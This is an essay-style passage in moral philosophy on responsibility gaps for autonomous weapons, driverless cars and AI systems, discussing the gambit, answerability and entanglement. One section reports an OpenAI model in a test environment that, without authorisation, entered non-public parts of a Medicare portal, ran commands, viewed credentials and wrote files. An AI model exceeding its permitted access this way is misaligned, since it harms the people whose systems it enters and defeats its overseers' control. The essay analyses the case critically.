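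They could reply that a burden becomes fair when someone volunteers for it. But as with the blank check, volunteering only takes away the major's grounds for complaint. It doesn't put her at fault, and Kiener thinks blame requires fault.

The character requirement also makes moral luck a bigger problem for the gambit than for the blank check. If a second major had made the same choice that night and her drone had wrecked the lorries and flown home, her character would be no better than the first major's. Taddeo and Blanchard could criticise both officers for taking the gamble, but it's hard to see how they could criticise only the one whose gamble failed.

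Perhaps we should understand the gambit as making the major responsible for her decision to use something unpredictable. The first two requirements are then much easier to meet, since she intended to use the drone and knew that it might surprise her. But her acceptance no longer explains why she is responsible. *The Start Button Problem* reaches the same result from her choice to activate the weapon. Wood (2024), replying to Isaac Taylor's article on collective responsibility, argues that in almost all cases there are people who are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows. If he is right, the major is responsible for the ambulance even if she said beforehand that she accepted no responsibility.

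Wood's claim is plausible about the decision to deploy but seems too broad about its consequences. An officer who sends out a patrol is responsible for sending it. But if the patrol's lorry skids on ice and hits a cyclist, few people would blame her for the injuries unless she should have known about the ice.

The 2022 paper is also unclear about whether accepting responsibility is a separate act from using the weapon. In one passage, people make the gambit by going ahead with an unpredictable weapon. In another, the gambit concerns the voluntary acceptance of responsibility for what may follow, not the decision to take part in an unpredictable operation. The difference matters if the major launches the drone while declaring that she accepts no responsibility. If acceptance is a separate act, she escapes the blame that a more conscientious colleague would bear. If launching counts as accepting,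 she can't escape the blame, but her consent consists only of the launch.

The best solution is probably to forbid anyone to launch the drone without first accepting responsibility for that launch, a rule that would also improve the blank check. An officer who launched it without accepting responsibility would be to blame for breaking the rule. Having to accept responsibility might also lead the major to ask what the drone does near roads, though it wouldn't make a careful officer blameworthy.

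Being informed and willing before the launch may not be enough to make the blame fair. *Meaningful human command* lists free choice, knowledge and a capacity to act during the events among the usual conditions of moral responsibility, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* calls for the capability to intervene. If the major loses contact with the drone after ten minutes, she can no longer intervene, even though she consented.

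### Why lethal weapons are excluded

Taddeo and Blanchard forbid the gambit for lethal weapons even when someone is willing to take it, because other people's lives are at stake. People near the target could die, while the major risks blame. Modern Diplomacy's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), a review of Taddeo's book, reports that she still holds this view. The 2022 paper supports it with three principles from just war theory, the ethics of when and how people may fight wars.

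The principle of distinction protects civilians from attack at all times. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that a weapon does not comply with this principle if nobody can predict how it will identify, select and attack human targets.

Military necessity limits an army to the force it needs. A lethal autonomous weapon could conceivably meet this condition in what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, when a people's survival is at stake. But such emergencies are rare, and the speed of these weapons may lower the threshold for using them against soldiers.

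The third principle is the moral equality of combatants, which holds that soldiers on both sides accept shared terms when they give up their right not to be killed. One of these terms is that the enemy will not kill them wantonly or cavalierly. Taddeo and Blanchard think that a soldier who dies because of an officer's lost gambit has not died on those terms. They would object to how he was killed even if the enemy was entitled to kill him.

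The argument from distinction depends on how unpredictable the weapon is, since every weapon sometimes misses. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* (2025), a podcast with Taddeo and the retired general Chris Deverell, one of the speakers imagines a system with a 99% chance of finding the right target, a 99% chance of selecting a suitable weapon and a 99% chance of hitting the target lawfully. If these chances are independent, everything goes right about 97 times in 100. The speaker says that such a system would be better than humans and asks why armies shouldn't use it. The comparison with humans is an assumption, not a measurement. But if it were true, anyone appealing to distinction would have to explain why an army should choose the method that kills more civilians.

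Taddeo and Blanchard could fall back on their argument from the moral equality of combatants, which concerns how soldiers die, not how many. But soldiers have always died from unintended effects. A shell aimed at a gun position may kill the cooks behind it, but a gunner who aimed with care did not treat their lives cavalierly. An officer who uses a well-tested weapon with a known error rate doesn't seem any more cavalier than the gunner. The argument is much stronger against weapons whose errors nobody can estimate.

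They also conclude that nobody can bear meaningful responsibility for what an unpredictable lethal weapon does. This doesn't seem to follow from the ban. If using the weapon is wrong, an officer who uses it without an excuse is at fault, and the families of the dead can blame her for using it. So a clear prohibition might leave fewer deaths with no one to blame than a gambit would.

### Does the line between lethal and non-lethal hold?

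Taddeo and Blanchard classify a weapon by what an army uses it for. Lethal weapons are used to kill or permanently injure people, while non-lethal weapons are used to incapacitate people without permanent injury, or to destroy or disable equipment. The major's drone is therefore non-lethal even if it carries explosives, and it still counts as non-lethal after the driver has lost his leg.

They know that non-lethal systems can cause bodily harm and excessive destruction, and even breach the principle of distinction. So they add the condition of high assurance that the risk of unintended deaths is as low as possible. In a footnote, they leave the acceptable level of risk to future work. In 2025, the Oxford Internet Institute's guests were still asking for standards on how much unpredictability to accept.

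Under this condition, the level of risk seems to matter at least as much as the purpose. A drone that bombs lorries beside a busy road may endanger more people than one that hunts soldiers in an empty desert. Someone could still treat the two drones differently because they think aiming at people is worse than endangering them. But the objection that the officer risks other people's lives applies to both drones.

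It would also apply far outside war. A surgeon who uses an AI tool that she can't fully predict risks her patient's life. This is usually permissible because the patient has agreed to it or, if he is unconscious, because she is operating for his benefit. Her willingness to take the blame if he dies doesn't give her any more right to operate.

A car maker is in a harder position, because the pedestrian has agreed to nothing and may gain nothing from the car that hits him. One speaker in the podcast infers from the driverless taxis in California and Arizona that people there have decided the risk of accidents is not severe enough to rule the taxis out, but some pedestrians in Arizona surely never agreed to that risk. A better defence is that nearly everyone uses the roads and would benefit if automated cars were safer than human drivers, so people share the gains as well as the risks. An ambulance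 driver on the enemy's side gains nothing from the major's drone. Taddeo and Blanchard can therefore support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without supporting one on driverless cars, but only if they consider what the people at risk have agreed to or stand to gain. That test may well rule out some non-lethal weapons too.

### Can a soldier under orders accept freely?

The gambit has to be voluntary, but soldiers act under orders. Taddeo and Blanchard cite Walzer's view that this makes soldiers less to blame, because their acts are not entirely their own. They add that people who deploy a weapon can take the gambit only if they have a choice about using it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* similarly excuses anyone who acts under force or coercion.

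The major's freedom to choose depends on what her colonel tells her. He might ask for a volunteer to take charge of the drone. He might order her to destroy the lorries and leave the method to her, which gives her a choice, though the alternative may be to send her own soldiers under fire. Or he might order her to use the drone and threaten her with a court martial if she refuses. Her acceptance would then count for very little, and the colonel should take the gambit himself because he made the decision.

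But the colonel, who is free to refuse, may know much less about the drone than she does. In that case neither of them has both the freedom and the understanding that the gambit requires, so neither can properly accept the blame alone. The army could address this by having her brief him in detail before he decides, or by letting her refuse.

An officer would have to be truly free to refuse. Students whose own professor asks them to join an experiment may agree because they are worried about their grades, so it helps if someone independent asks them. The major may worry about her next promotion, so someone other than the colonel should ask her, and a refusal should stay out of her file. Even then, if the army asks one officer after another until somebody agrees, the person who accepts responsibility for the drone may be the one least troubled by the risk. A sensible army would treat two or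 three refusals from people who know the drone as a reason not to fly it.

There is some sign that people in defence hesitate for this reason. One speaker in the podcast lists concern about individual responsibility and liability for barely tested technology among the things that slow its adoption.

### What the army owes the person who accepts

Taddeo and Blanchard make eight recommendations to help people decide whether to take the gambit for non-lethal weapons. They address the recommendations mainly to armed forces, but say these are also relevant to technology providers.

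Four of them would help the major understand the drone. The army should buy interpretable systems, whose workings people can follow directly, because a separate explanation of an opaque system may misdescribe it. The army should also assess what makes the drone's choice of targets hard to predict, and work to make it more predictable. The people who decide on the drone's use should know the technology and the area of operations well. They should also be able to trace how the makers specified and developed the drone and how the army bought it, and promptly receive any new information about it.

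One recommendation is that every decision to use such a weapon should follow an analysis of risks and benefits and satisfy the principle of necessity, with attention to the safety of the army's own personnel. This gives the major grounds to refuse if the analysis is unfavorable.

To limit the harm, the army should guard against lethal outcomes, for example by assessing proportionality, studying the area beforehand and fitting a remote switch. The last two recommendations are for when things go wrong anyway. The army should have a process for identifying mistakes, assessing the harm they caused and providing a remedy, and it should audit both the weapon and its own procedures for buying and using it. Taddeo and Blanchard add that compensating the ambulance driver would discharge the army's own accountability for what its people decide, without cancelling the major's blame.

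Most of this would be worth doing even if nobody took a gambit, because it would make accidents rarer and easier to investigate. But the eight recommendations don't include letting the major refuse without suffering for it. This is a serious omission, since the whole proposal depends on her being free to refuse.

Armies may also fail to follow the recommendations, as Bartek Chomanski has argued in a reply to the 2022 paper. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap that AI creates to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. That seems too strong if the army followed all eight recommendations and the drone hit the ambulance anyway. But if the army bought an opaque system, told the major little about it and still asked her to accept responsibility, the driver should blame the army, however willingly the major agreed.

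## Can someone owe victims an answer without being at fault?

After the drone's attack, the ambulance driver may want compensation and a culprit, but he may also want the major to tell him why she launched the drone that night, what she did to keep it away from people like him, and how she will prevent another attack. Kiener thinks the major can take on a duty to give him these answers by saying that she takes responsibility, even if she was not at fault. He proposed this in 2022 as an alternative to blank checks, after arguing that no declaration can make a faultless person blameworthy.

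The major would take on answerability, including any duties to apologise and follow up. Kiener calls the ability to do this a normative power, which is the ability to change what people owe one another just by communicating the intention to do so. A patient uses such a power when she consents to an operation, because her words give the surgeon permission to operate. The major's words would give the ambulance driver a right to an answer. The major could say them before the launch or after the attack, whereas a blank check works only in advance. Kiener also allows that in informal settings an apology may have the same effect without an explicit declaration.

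The major doesn't accept blame by doing this. If her answer shows that she ignored a warning about the road, the driver can blame her for ignoring it, but he could have done that even if she hadn't taken responsibility.

### Kiener's answerability and Shoemaker's

David Shoemaker uses "answerability" more narrowly. He holds that a person is answerable for something only if it reflects the quality of her judgement. According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), a harm meets Shoemaker's condition when either the person still endorses her reason for acting, despite the harm, or it makes sense for her to look back at how she decided and change it.

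On Shoemaker's account, a doctor who signed a report without opening the scan is answerable for the missed tumour because she has an obvious reason to change how she works. If she examined the scan properly and still missed the tumour, she may have nothing to change. She then seems not to be answerable on Shoemaker's account, but Kiener thinks the patient may still be entitled to hear from her. The major's case is less clear. If she still thinks destroying the lorries was worth the risk to people nearby, the driver's injury may reflect her judgement after all.

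Kiener also says that to answer properly, the major has to give her reasons, including what good she thought the mission would do. An eyewitness could describe the drone's route just as accurately, but such a detached report would not be an answer in Kiener's sense, because the eyewitness has no conduct of her own to justify.

### The argument from promising

Kiener's main argument for the power to take responsibility borrows from David Owens, who explains why promises bind people. Suppose a friend promises to help you move house on Saturday. You can now insist that he come, or let him off. Owens thinks people have an interest in this sort of control over what others owe them, partly because it can even out a relationship in which one person has more power. Your friend has a matching interest in being able to give you that control. Kiener extends the idea as follows:

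1. People can bind themselves by promising because this serves an interest in controlling what others owe us, and a matching interest in being able to grant such control.
2. People who suffer harm have a similar interest in having a right to an explanation, an apology and follow-up, and in deciding whether to insist on them.
3. Those involved in the harm have a matching interest in being able to give the victims this right.
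4. If nobody is answerable for what an autonomous system did, only a power to make oneself answerable could serve these interests.
5. So if Owens is right about promising, people have that power too.

In step 2, having a right to an explanation is different from getting one. The army might send the ambulance driver a courteous letter on a press officer's advice, then stop replying once reporters lose interest. If the major owes him an explanation, he can insist on it or tell her he never wants to hear from her again. Kiener thinks this choice gives victims an active part in what happens after the harm, and that denying them that choice would be degrading.

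This seems true of many victims, but it doesn't follow that the power exists. Debtors have a strong interest in being able to cancel their debts by announcement, and they can't. Kiener could reply that cancelling a debt takes something away from the creditor, while taking responsibility burdens only the person who does it. That removes one reason to deny the power, but philosophers who explain promises differently, for instance by the trust that a promise invites, would still have no particular reason to accept the comparison.

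It's also not obvious why the major needs a new power when she could just promise the driver that she will answer his questions, visit him in hospital and press for a rule against flying these drones near roads. If he accepts, she owes him all of that, and the ordinary account of promising explains why. The apology seems to be the only thing on Kiener's list that a promise can't supply. The major can promise to say she is sorry, but this doesn't make her the right person to apologise.

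### The contractualist argument

For readers who reject Owens's account, Kiener offers a contractualist argument. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think a moral principle is correct if nobody could reasonably reject it as a basis for free and informed agreement. Gary Watson applied this test to promises and argued that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people bind themselves, because everyone needs to coordinate with and rely on others.

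Kiener applies the same test to a principle that lets people make themselves answerable for harm. Victims gain someone who owes them an answer, and the burden falls only on volunteers. Two likely grounds for rejecting the principle don't apply, because volunteers don't become liable to blame or punishment and only people involved in developing or using the system can volunteer.

Some victims could still object. Suppose a hospital persuades a junior doctor to take responsibility for the missed tumour while the managers who bought the diagnostic AI avoid scrutiny. The patient could reasonably reject a principle under which the junior doctor's acceptance excused the managers. The principle should therefore say that one person's acceptance doesn't reduce what anyone else owes, and with that addition it looks hard to reject.

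However, the contractualist argument is less independent of the argument from promising than it seems, because both assume that victims care about having a right to an answer and not just about receiving one. Someone who doubts this will find neither convincing.

### What should the lorry driver do?

The same question arises without any technology in Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the example to illustrate what he called agent-regret, which is sorrow together with a wish that one's own actions had not contributed to what happened. Many philosophers deny that the driver is morally responsible for the death. Kent Ethics Seminars' *The Scope of Moral Responsibility* (2022), the abstract of a talk by Kiener, lists their reasons: the driver could not have foreseen the accident, he could not have prevented it when it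 happened, and his conduct showed no other flaw.

Still, it would be terrible if he told the parents that their child had been unlucky and that it had nothing to do with him. Susan Wolf calls this sort of response appalling. In her view, it is valuable to acknowledge that people affect one another by accident as well as on purpose. A driver who did so would accept some burden for the parents' sake, much as a generous person gives something up to help others.

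Wolf explains why people would think badly of a driver who shrugged. But nobody has a right to another person's generosity, so her account doesn't obviously entitle the parents to anything. David Enoch asks more of the driver. He thinks the driver isn't responsible immediately after the accident but can and should take responsibility by an act of will. In 2022, Kiener similarly thought that taking responsibility can be obligatory if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it. He cited Adam Smith, who thought it extremely brutal not to apologize.

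On this view, if the driver refuses to take responsibility, the parents could blame him for refusing, but oddly, he still wouldn't owe them an answer about the accident, because he never took on the obligation to give one.

### Strict answerability

In his later work, Kiener avoids this result by arguing that the driver is answerable from the start. His article *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) introduces what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, which consists of three claims that are plausible individually but cannot all be true. One set of claims that fits this description is:

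- The driver owes the parents an apology.
- People owe apologies only for what they are morally responsible for.
- The driver is not morally responsible for the death, because he was not at fault.

Kiener proposes that the driver is responsible without being at fault, and calls this kind of responsibility strict moral answerability. It is the central idea of his book *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

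In *AI and Responsibility*, he gives two conditions that are together enough to make a person strictly answerable for a harm:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

The lorry driver meets both, since anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. The parents can therefore ask him to account for what happened. He might say only that he did his best, that he failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know that he took due care.

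Strict answerability resembles strict liability in that neither requires intent, recklessness or negligence. Evidence of due care doesn't help a defendant under strict liability, but the lorry driver can use it to show that blaming him would be unfair. The 2025 book draws on the reverse burden of proof in criminal law, under which a defendant has to prove something that the prosecution would normally have to disprove. The lorry driver is in a similar position in that the parents may question him without first showing that he did anything wrong.

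Kiener's argument for strict answerability starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason still applies after a person fails to do what it favours. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. Similarly, Kiener argues, the lorry driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. Since he can't undo the death, he ought to do the next best thing. That includes answering the parents, because treating the death as none of his business would disrespect them and hurt them again.

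The comparison isn't perfect, because the father failed to do what he had reason to do, while the driver, as Kiener accepts, took every precaution that anyone could reasonably expect. The driver fell short only in that his precautions didn't work. Kiener's argument therefore requires that the driver had a reason not to hit the child, in addition to his reason to drive carefully. That seems plausible, since the point of driving carefully is to protect people.

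Kiener presents strict answerability only as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver, so it needs to be compared with Wolf's and Enoch's explanations. Suppose the driver moves to another town without speaking to the parents. A year later they write and ask him to tell them, in his own words, how he came to hit their child. He would rather forget the accident and throws the letter away. He seems to have failed to give them something they had a right to, which is a stronger criticism than calling him ungenerous. He also seems to owe them a reply even though he never took responsibility. If these judgements are right, they support Kiener's later view, though someone who sees the reply as an act of kindness will probably not be persuaded.

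### Does anyone still need to take responsibility?

The major also seems to meet both conditions. She contributed to the ambulance driver's injury by launching the drone, and she had an obligation to guard against hitting anyone other than her target. If Kiener's later view is correct, she owed the driver an answer as soon as the drone hit him, so a declaration would not create her obligation to answer.

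This weakens the argument from promising in cases like hers, because step 4 relies on the assumption that nobody is answerable and that only a declaration can change this. In 2022, Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist. He now denies that they do, at least for answerability, but he hasn't abandoned the idea of a power to take responsibility, and his 2025 book has chapters on both ideas.

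He now sees a different purpose for the declaration. He thinks that so many people are usually answerable for what an AI system does that victims cannot question them all, and that singling out a few would be unjust. Someone who takes responsibility permits others to hold her answerable, so they do not treat her unfairly by doing so. Without the declaration, the ambulance driver might have to choose among the major, her colonel and several engineers, none of whom has more reason than the others to come forward.

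A declaration can also make a vague obligation more precise. Kiener compares it to promising to help a friend who already had some claim to your help. You may have owed him help with his move anyway, but he can plan around a promise to arrive at nine with a van. The major could tell the ambulance driver that she will see him within a week, bring the records of the flight and come back after the army's inquiry. She was already answerable to him in general, but he would now know what to expect and whom to call if it doesn't happen.

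So where the two conditions of strict answerability hold, a person owes victims an answer whether or not they have taken responsibility. Taking responsibility is still useful for organising who answers and how. For anyone who rejects strict answerability, taking responsibility must also create the obligation to answer, and the doubts about whether a declaration can create responsibility remain.

### Apologies

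Those doubts are strongest about apologies. Several writers whom Kiener cites, including Trudy Govier and Wilhelm Verwoerd, hold that apologising for something means admitting responsibility for it, and that a person who wasn't responsible is only expressing regret. Kiener uses this to show that a victim's needs can't by themselves make an apology appropriate. A nurse who had nothing to do with the attack would be apologising for something she wasn't responsible for, however much her apology would comfort the ambulance driver.

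But the point is also a problem for his own proposal. In 2022 he held that the major was not responsible for the attack before she declared that she was, and it is strange that the declaration alone could make her a suitable person to apologise for it. He had objected to blank checks on similar grounds.

Kiener can answer part of this. Answerability consists of obligations, and people often create obligations by declaration, but they don't create fault that way. This explains how the major could come to owe the driver a visit, but it doesn't explain the apology, because someone who apologises also makes a claim about the past. Strict answerability explains the apology better, because on that view the major was responsible for the injury all along. She can sincerely apologise for contributing to it without pretending that she was careless.

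### Do victims' needs already create the obligation?

One could argue that all these theories are unnecessary. Perhaps the major ought to tell the ambulance driver what happened simply because he badly needs to know and she can easily tell him.

Kiener replies that this depends on what the victim needs. If he needs a right to an explanation, that need can't create the right. Your neighbour might have a strong interest in your being obliged to paint his house, but that doesn't oblige you to paint it. If he needs only the explanation itself, Kiener grants that there may be an obligation to help people when it would benefit them greatly and burden the helper little. But such obligations are usually general, like the obligation to give to charity, and don't give any particular person a claim.

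The last part of this reply seems too quick. Suppose you are the only person who saw a car hit a cyclist. If his family asks what you saw and you refuse to say, you wrong them in particular. Need can therefore create a fairly specific obligation to provide information. It doesn't follow that you have to justify your own conduct or apologise, and you wouldn't have to do anything to prevent further accidents. The major's position differs from yours on these three points. So the objection succeeds for the duty to give the facts about the flight, but not for most of what Kiener means by answerability.

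### What if nobody accepts?

Kiener concedes that his 2022 proposal may only narrow the gap, because people can refuse to take responsibility. He expects some to accept it because they care about the victims, or because they don't want to be the kind of person who walks away. He also thinks institutions could make acceptance a condition of certain posts. The army could require every officer who uses these drones to agree in advance to answer for any harm the drones cause.

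He had rejected this arrangement for blank checks because it would impose strict liability on the general. He thinks it is acceptable for answerability because an officer who has to explain herself takes part in a conversation between equals and can defend what she did. A court that punished her regardless of fault would ignore her defence.

The difference is real, but answering can also be a burden. The major may have to sit across from a man who has lost a leg and tell him that the operation seemed worth the risk. Her explanation might also help his lawyers sue the army or lead a prosecutor to charge her. An officer who expects this will say as little as possible, so victims will learn little from her. An army that made answerability a condition of the job should therefore offer her support, and a legislature might stop courts from treating an apology as proof of fault. But neither could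 reasonably protect her from the consequences if her answer revealed negligence.

### Victims who want punishment

An answer will not satisfy some victims. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused, but no one deserves the punishment. The families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers might listen to the general's explanation and still want her imprisoned.

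Kiener accepts that victims may have such an interest, but he doesn't think it supports a power to make oneself punishable. The argument from promising relied on interests on both sides, and the people facing punishment would hardly share the victims' interest. In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022), Kiener asks whether we should satisfy the desire to blame someone for what an AI system does or try to overcome it. He grants that blame can be valuable, for example because it helps people defend shared values.

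*AI and Responsibility* challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain why anyone would still need blame if people reliably answered for harm. Blame may follow if an answer reveals fault, but the paper argues that we shouldn't seek blame for its own sake.

If the general took due care, punishing her would be unjust however much the families wanted it. But their desire for retribution would remain, and they may direct it at whoever agreed to answer. If the general volunteers to explain the attack, the public could treat her explanation as a confession. Making people answerable therefore doesn't close Danaher's retribution gap, and an institution that asks someone to answer should say clearly that she is not confessing to a crime.

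### What if nobody can explain what the system did?

The ambulance driver may also ask why the drone followed him, and perhaps nobody knows. In his 2022 essay, Kiener mentions Google's image-recognition model Inception v3, which can base a single decision on more than 20 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Nobody could work through them all. If answering meant explaining how such a system reached its decision, the major would often have nothing to say.

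Kiener replies that she has to explain her own conduct, not the drone's internal workings. She can say why she chose the drone over artillery, what tests she had seen, and how she tried to keep the drone inside the depot. If she admits that nobody could have told her how it would choose between two warm engines, the driver can ask why she launched it anyway, and she can answer because the question is about her own reasons.

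This reply works better for explanation than for prevention. The major can't confidently promise to correct behaviour that nobody understands. She could promise to keep the drone away from roads or to stop using it, but if she has no power to do either, the driver may feel that her answer is worth little.

### Jason Kwon and the Medicare breach

On 6 October 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee to answer for the actions of one of the company's AI agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), OpenAI had asked a model in an internal training and evaluation environment to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the information and, without authorisation, got into non-public parts of a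 statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

The breach happened in June. The Straits Times article *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that OpenAI learnt of it in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

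Kwon was talking about this delay when he told the committee that the response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but he now thought it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. That is an admission of fault by the company, because people there knew about the breach and chose to wait. Australians can therefore demand an explanation for the delay without relying on strict answerability.

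The breach itself is closer to a faultless harm. Kwon described it as accidental, though KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said it "should not have happened". He told the committee that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that went off if they used the internet in ways they were not supposed to. If OpenAI had no good reason for not doing this in June, it was at fault for the breach as well. If it had one, strict answerability would still require it to tell Australia the reason, since it was running the tests and had an obligation to guard against this type of harm.

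Whether Kwon took responsibility himself is less clear. At the hearing he spoke mostly in the plural, saying "We are sorry" and that "we" had work to do to rebuild trust. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers, KBC reported that he replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation". He was giving other people's reasons, which is closer to what Kiener's eyewitness does than to justifying his own conduct. In these reports he doesn't say that he took part in the decision to wait, or that he would personally do anything about it.

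He did use the singular once, in a statement to the media before the hearing. The Straits Times quoted him as saying "I'm sorry for what happened". But he took no questions there, and when he did answer questions, he spoke in the company's name. "I'm sorry" can also express sympathy, as it does at a funeral, so it's weak evidence that he made himself answerable.

It makes more sense to read Kwon's testimony as the company's answer. An executive who signs a contract for a company binds the company and not himself, and an executive can presumably take responsibility in the same way. If Kwon had left OpenAI the next day, OpenAI would still owe Australia what he described, including immediate notice of any new breach and a review of its agents' testing back to November 2025. Few people would expect Kwon to keep explaining the matter from his new job. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for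 Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) had also reported OpenAI's apology, along with its plan for an Australian task force, a week before he arrived.

His appearance still gave the committee a person who had to respond to its questions, which the written apology hadn't. The committee obtained reasons for the delay and an admission that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. But Australians didn't hear from whoever decided to wait, or from Sam Altman, the head of the company, who declined to appear and sent Kwon.

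The case also shows how much can depend on voluntary acceptance. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to Parliament that it was up to them whether to notify anyone of such breaches. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification. The Australian government then announced that it would make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator that could impose significant penalties. It also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to criminal law. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the proposed offence would apply when a company develops a model that engages in harmful activities and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would therefore require fault, while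 the reporting duty would apply whether or not the company had been careless. As these outlets describe them, both measures are aimed at companies, so the employees who decided to wait would not have to come forward.

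## Who is close enough to the harm to answer for it?

A man crosses an unlit road at night with a rolled-up carpet on his shoulder. The network in a driverless taxi has never processed an image quite like this, and it doesn't classify him as a person until it is too late to brake, so the taxi hits and kills him. The company had tested the taxi carefully, and nobody had ignored a warning. His widow wants someone to answer to her. Kiener argued in 2022 that certain people could give her a right to an answer by taking responsibility. A retired teacher in another country couldn't do this, however sincerely she offered. If she wrote to take responsibility for the crash, the widow would probably be baffled, or suspect that the company was behind the letter.

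### The edge of a person's agency

Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, explains this limit by distinguishing the core of a person's agency from its penumbra. People are responsible for what lies in the core, such as what they do on purpose, whether or not they accept responsibility. The penumbra contains things that are close to them but not quite theirs. Enoch's examples are what one's child does, what one's country does, and the effects of one's own actions that one neither intended nor foresaw. A person can take responsibility for these things by an act of will, as Enoch thinks the lorry driver should, but not for something wholly unrelated to them, like the movements of the planets.

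This gives the right result for the retired teacher, but other cases are harder. The shopkeeper who sold the man his carpet that evening also contributed to his death without intending or foreseeing it, so Enoch's last example seems to cover her. She might well feel awful, but few people would think she could make herself answerable to the widow for the crash.

Kiener finds the idea of a penumbra too vague and instead requires involvement in developing or using the AI system, which excludes the shopkeeper. He argues that only people who were involved can respond meaningfully to the victims. An outsider who claimed responsibility might insult the victims or distract attention from the people who should come forward.

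Kiener's reason for requiring involvement doesn't fit the requirement perfectly. An accident investigator who spent six months on the crash could explain it to the widow better than anyone at the company, but she wasn't involved. Kiener would presumably treat her like an eyewitness, who has no conduct of her own to justify. That seems right, but it means involvement matters in itself, not only because it helps a person give victims what they want. His view is then closer to Enoch's than he suggests.

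The condition also covers many people. Years before the crash, a student was paid to draw boxes around pedestrians in the company's training images, so she was involved in developing the taxi. A passenger was involved in using it. It would be odd for either of them to give the widow her answer, so Kiener needs a way to compare degrees of involvement.

### Proximity and relevance

He suggests two measures, proximity and relevance. Proximity is how near a person's conduct was to the harm in time or space, and relevance is how important their contribution was. The higher someone scores on both, the more likely they can give victims what they are looking for, and the more valuable it is if they take responsibility.

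Kiener doesn't apply the measures to particular people in detail. The taxi company has no commander, but a plausible ranking would include someone with a similar role, the fleet manager who decided which roads the taxis would serve that night.

| Person | What they did | Proximity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Watched a dozen taxis on a screen and had no time to intervene | Highest (seconds) | Lowest |
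| Fleet manager, in the commander's role | Sent the taxi onto the unlit road | High (hours) | Fairly high |
| Executive | Approved the service in this city | Low (months) | Fairly high |
| Engineer | Trained the network that detects pedestrians | Lowest (a year or more) | Highest |

The operator and the engineer rank in opposite order on the two measures, closeness to the outcome and contribution to it. Kiener expects this sort of conflict. He notes that users are normally closer to the outcome, but that the computer scientists may have contributed more if the user only used the system as intended. He gives no rule for weighing closeness against contribution.

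Who should answer may depend on what the widow wants to know. The operator should tell her whether anyone noticed her husband before the taxi hit him, but she needs the engineer to explain why the taxi didn't recognise a man carrying a carpet. So neither measure is more important in general, and a company that could name only one person would have to guess which questions the family will ask, or choose someone who can get the others to help.

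Both measures also leave out the power to prevent further harm. An executive who joins the company a week after the crash scores zero on proximity and relevance, yet she can take every taxi off unlit roads by the evening, which the engineer can't. Since Kiener includes prevention among the duties of an answerable person, it is strange that his measures leave out who can prevent the next crash.

The two measures often conflict less in war. The officer who sends Sparrow's aircraft on its mission does fairly well on both, because she acts only hours before the attack and chooses where the aircraft goes. That may be one reason so many proposals pick the commander. But the case for picking her weakens as a weapon decides more for itself, because the people who shaped how it decides then contribute more to the harm.

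### Goetze's case for the engineer

Software developers are often furthest from the harm, but Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that they should still take responsibility for it. Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, and bases the argument on vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what someone or something else does.

Goetze's main example is a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. People expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. The parents have shaped how the child behaves, and nobody can say exactly where their influence stops. Goetze calls this moral entanglement. It exists when someone's connection to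 another person, animal, group or machine makes it unclear where her own agency ends. If the other causes harm, she has reason to do roughly what someone at fault would have to do.

An engineer is entangled with her system in two ways. First, her choices are built into how it responds to its surroundings, even if it learned from data, because she chose the data, set its training goals and decided when training was finished. Second, her profession is part of who she is, and it makes her better placed than most people to anticipate and correct the system's errors.

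According to Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, a strong entanglement creates an obligation to take responsibility, while a weak one gives only some reason to do so. The strength depends on how central the connection is to the person's identity, which is why a parent who refuses to apologise for a child seems worse than a citizen who refuses to apologise for a government.

This way of measuring strength implies that engineers who care less about their work also owe less for the harm it causes. Suppose two engineers did the same work on the taxi's network, but one is proud of her profession and the other sees it as a way to pay the rent. The widow's claim on them can hardly depend on that difference. Goetze could reply that the role matters and not the person's attachment to it, but then we need another explanation of why certain roles bind people more tightly than others.

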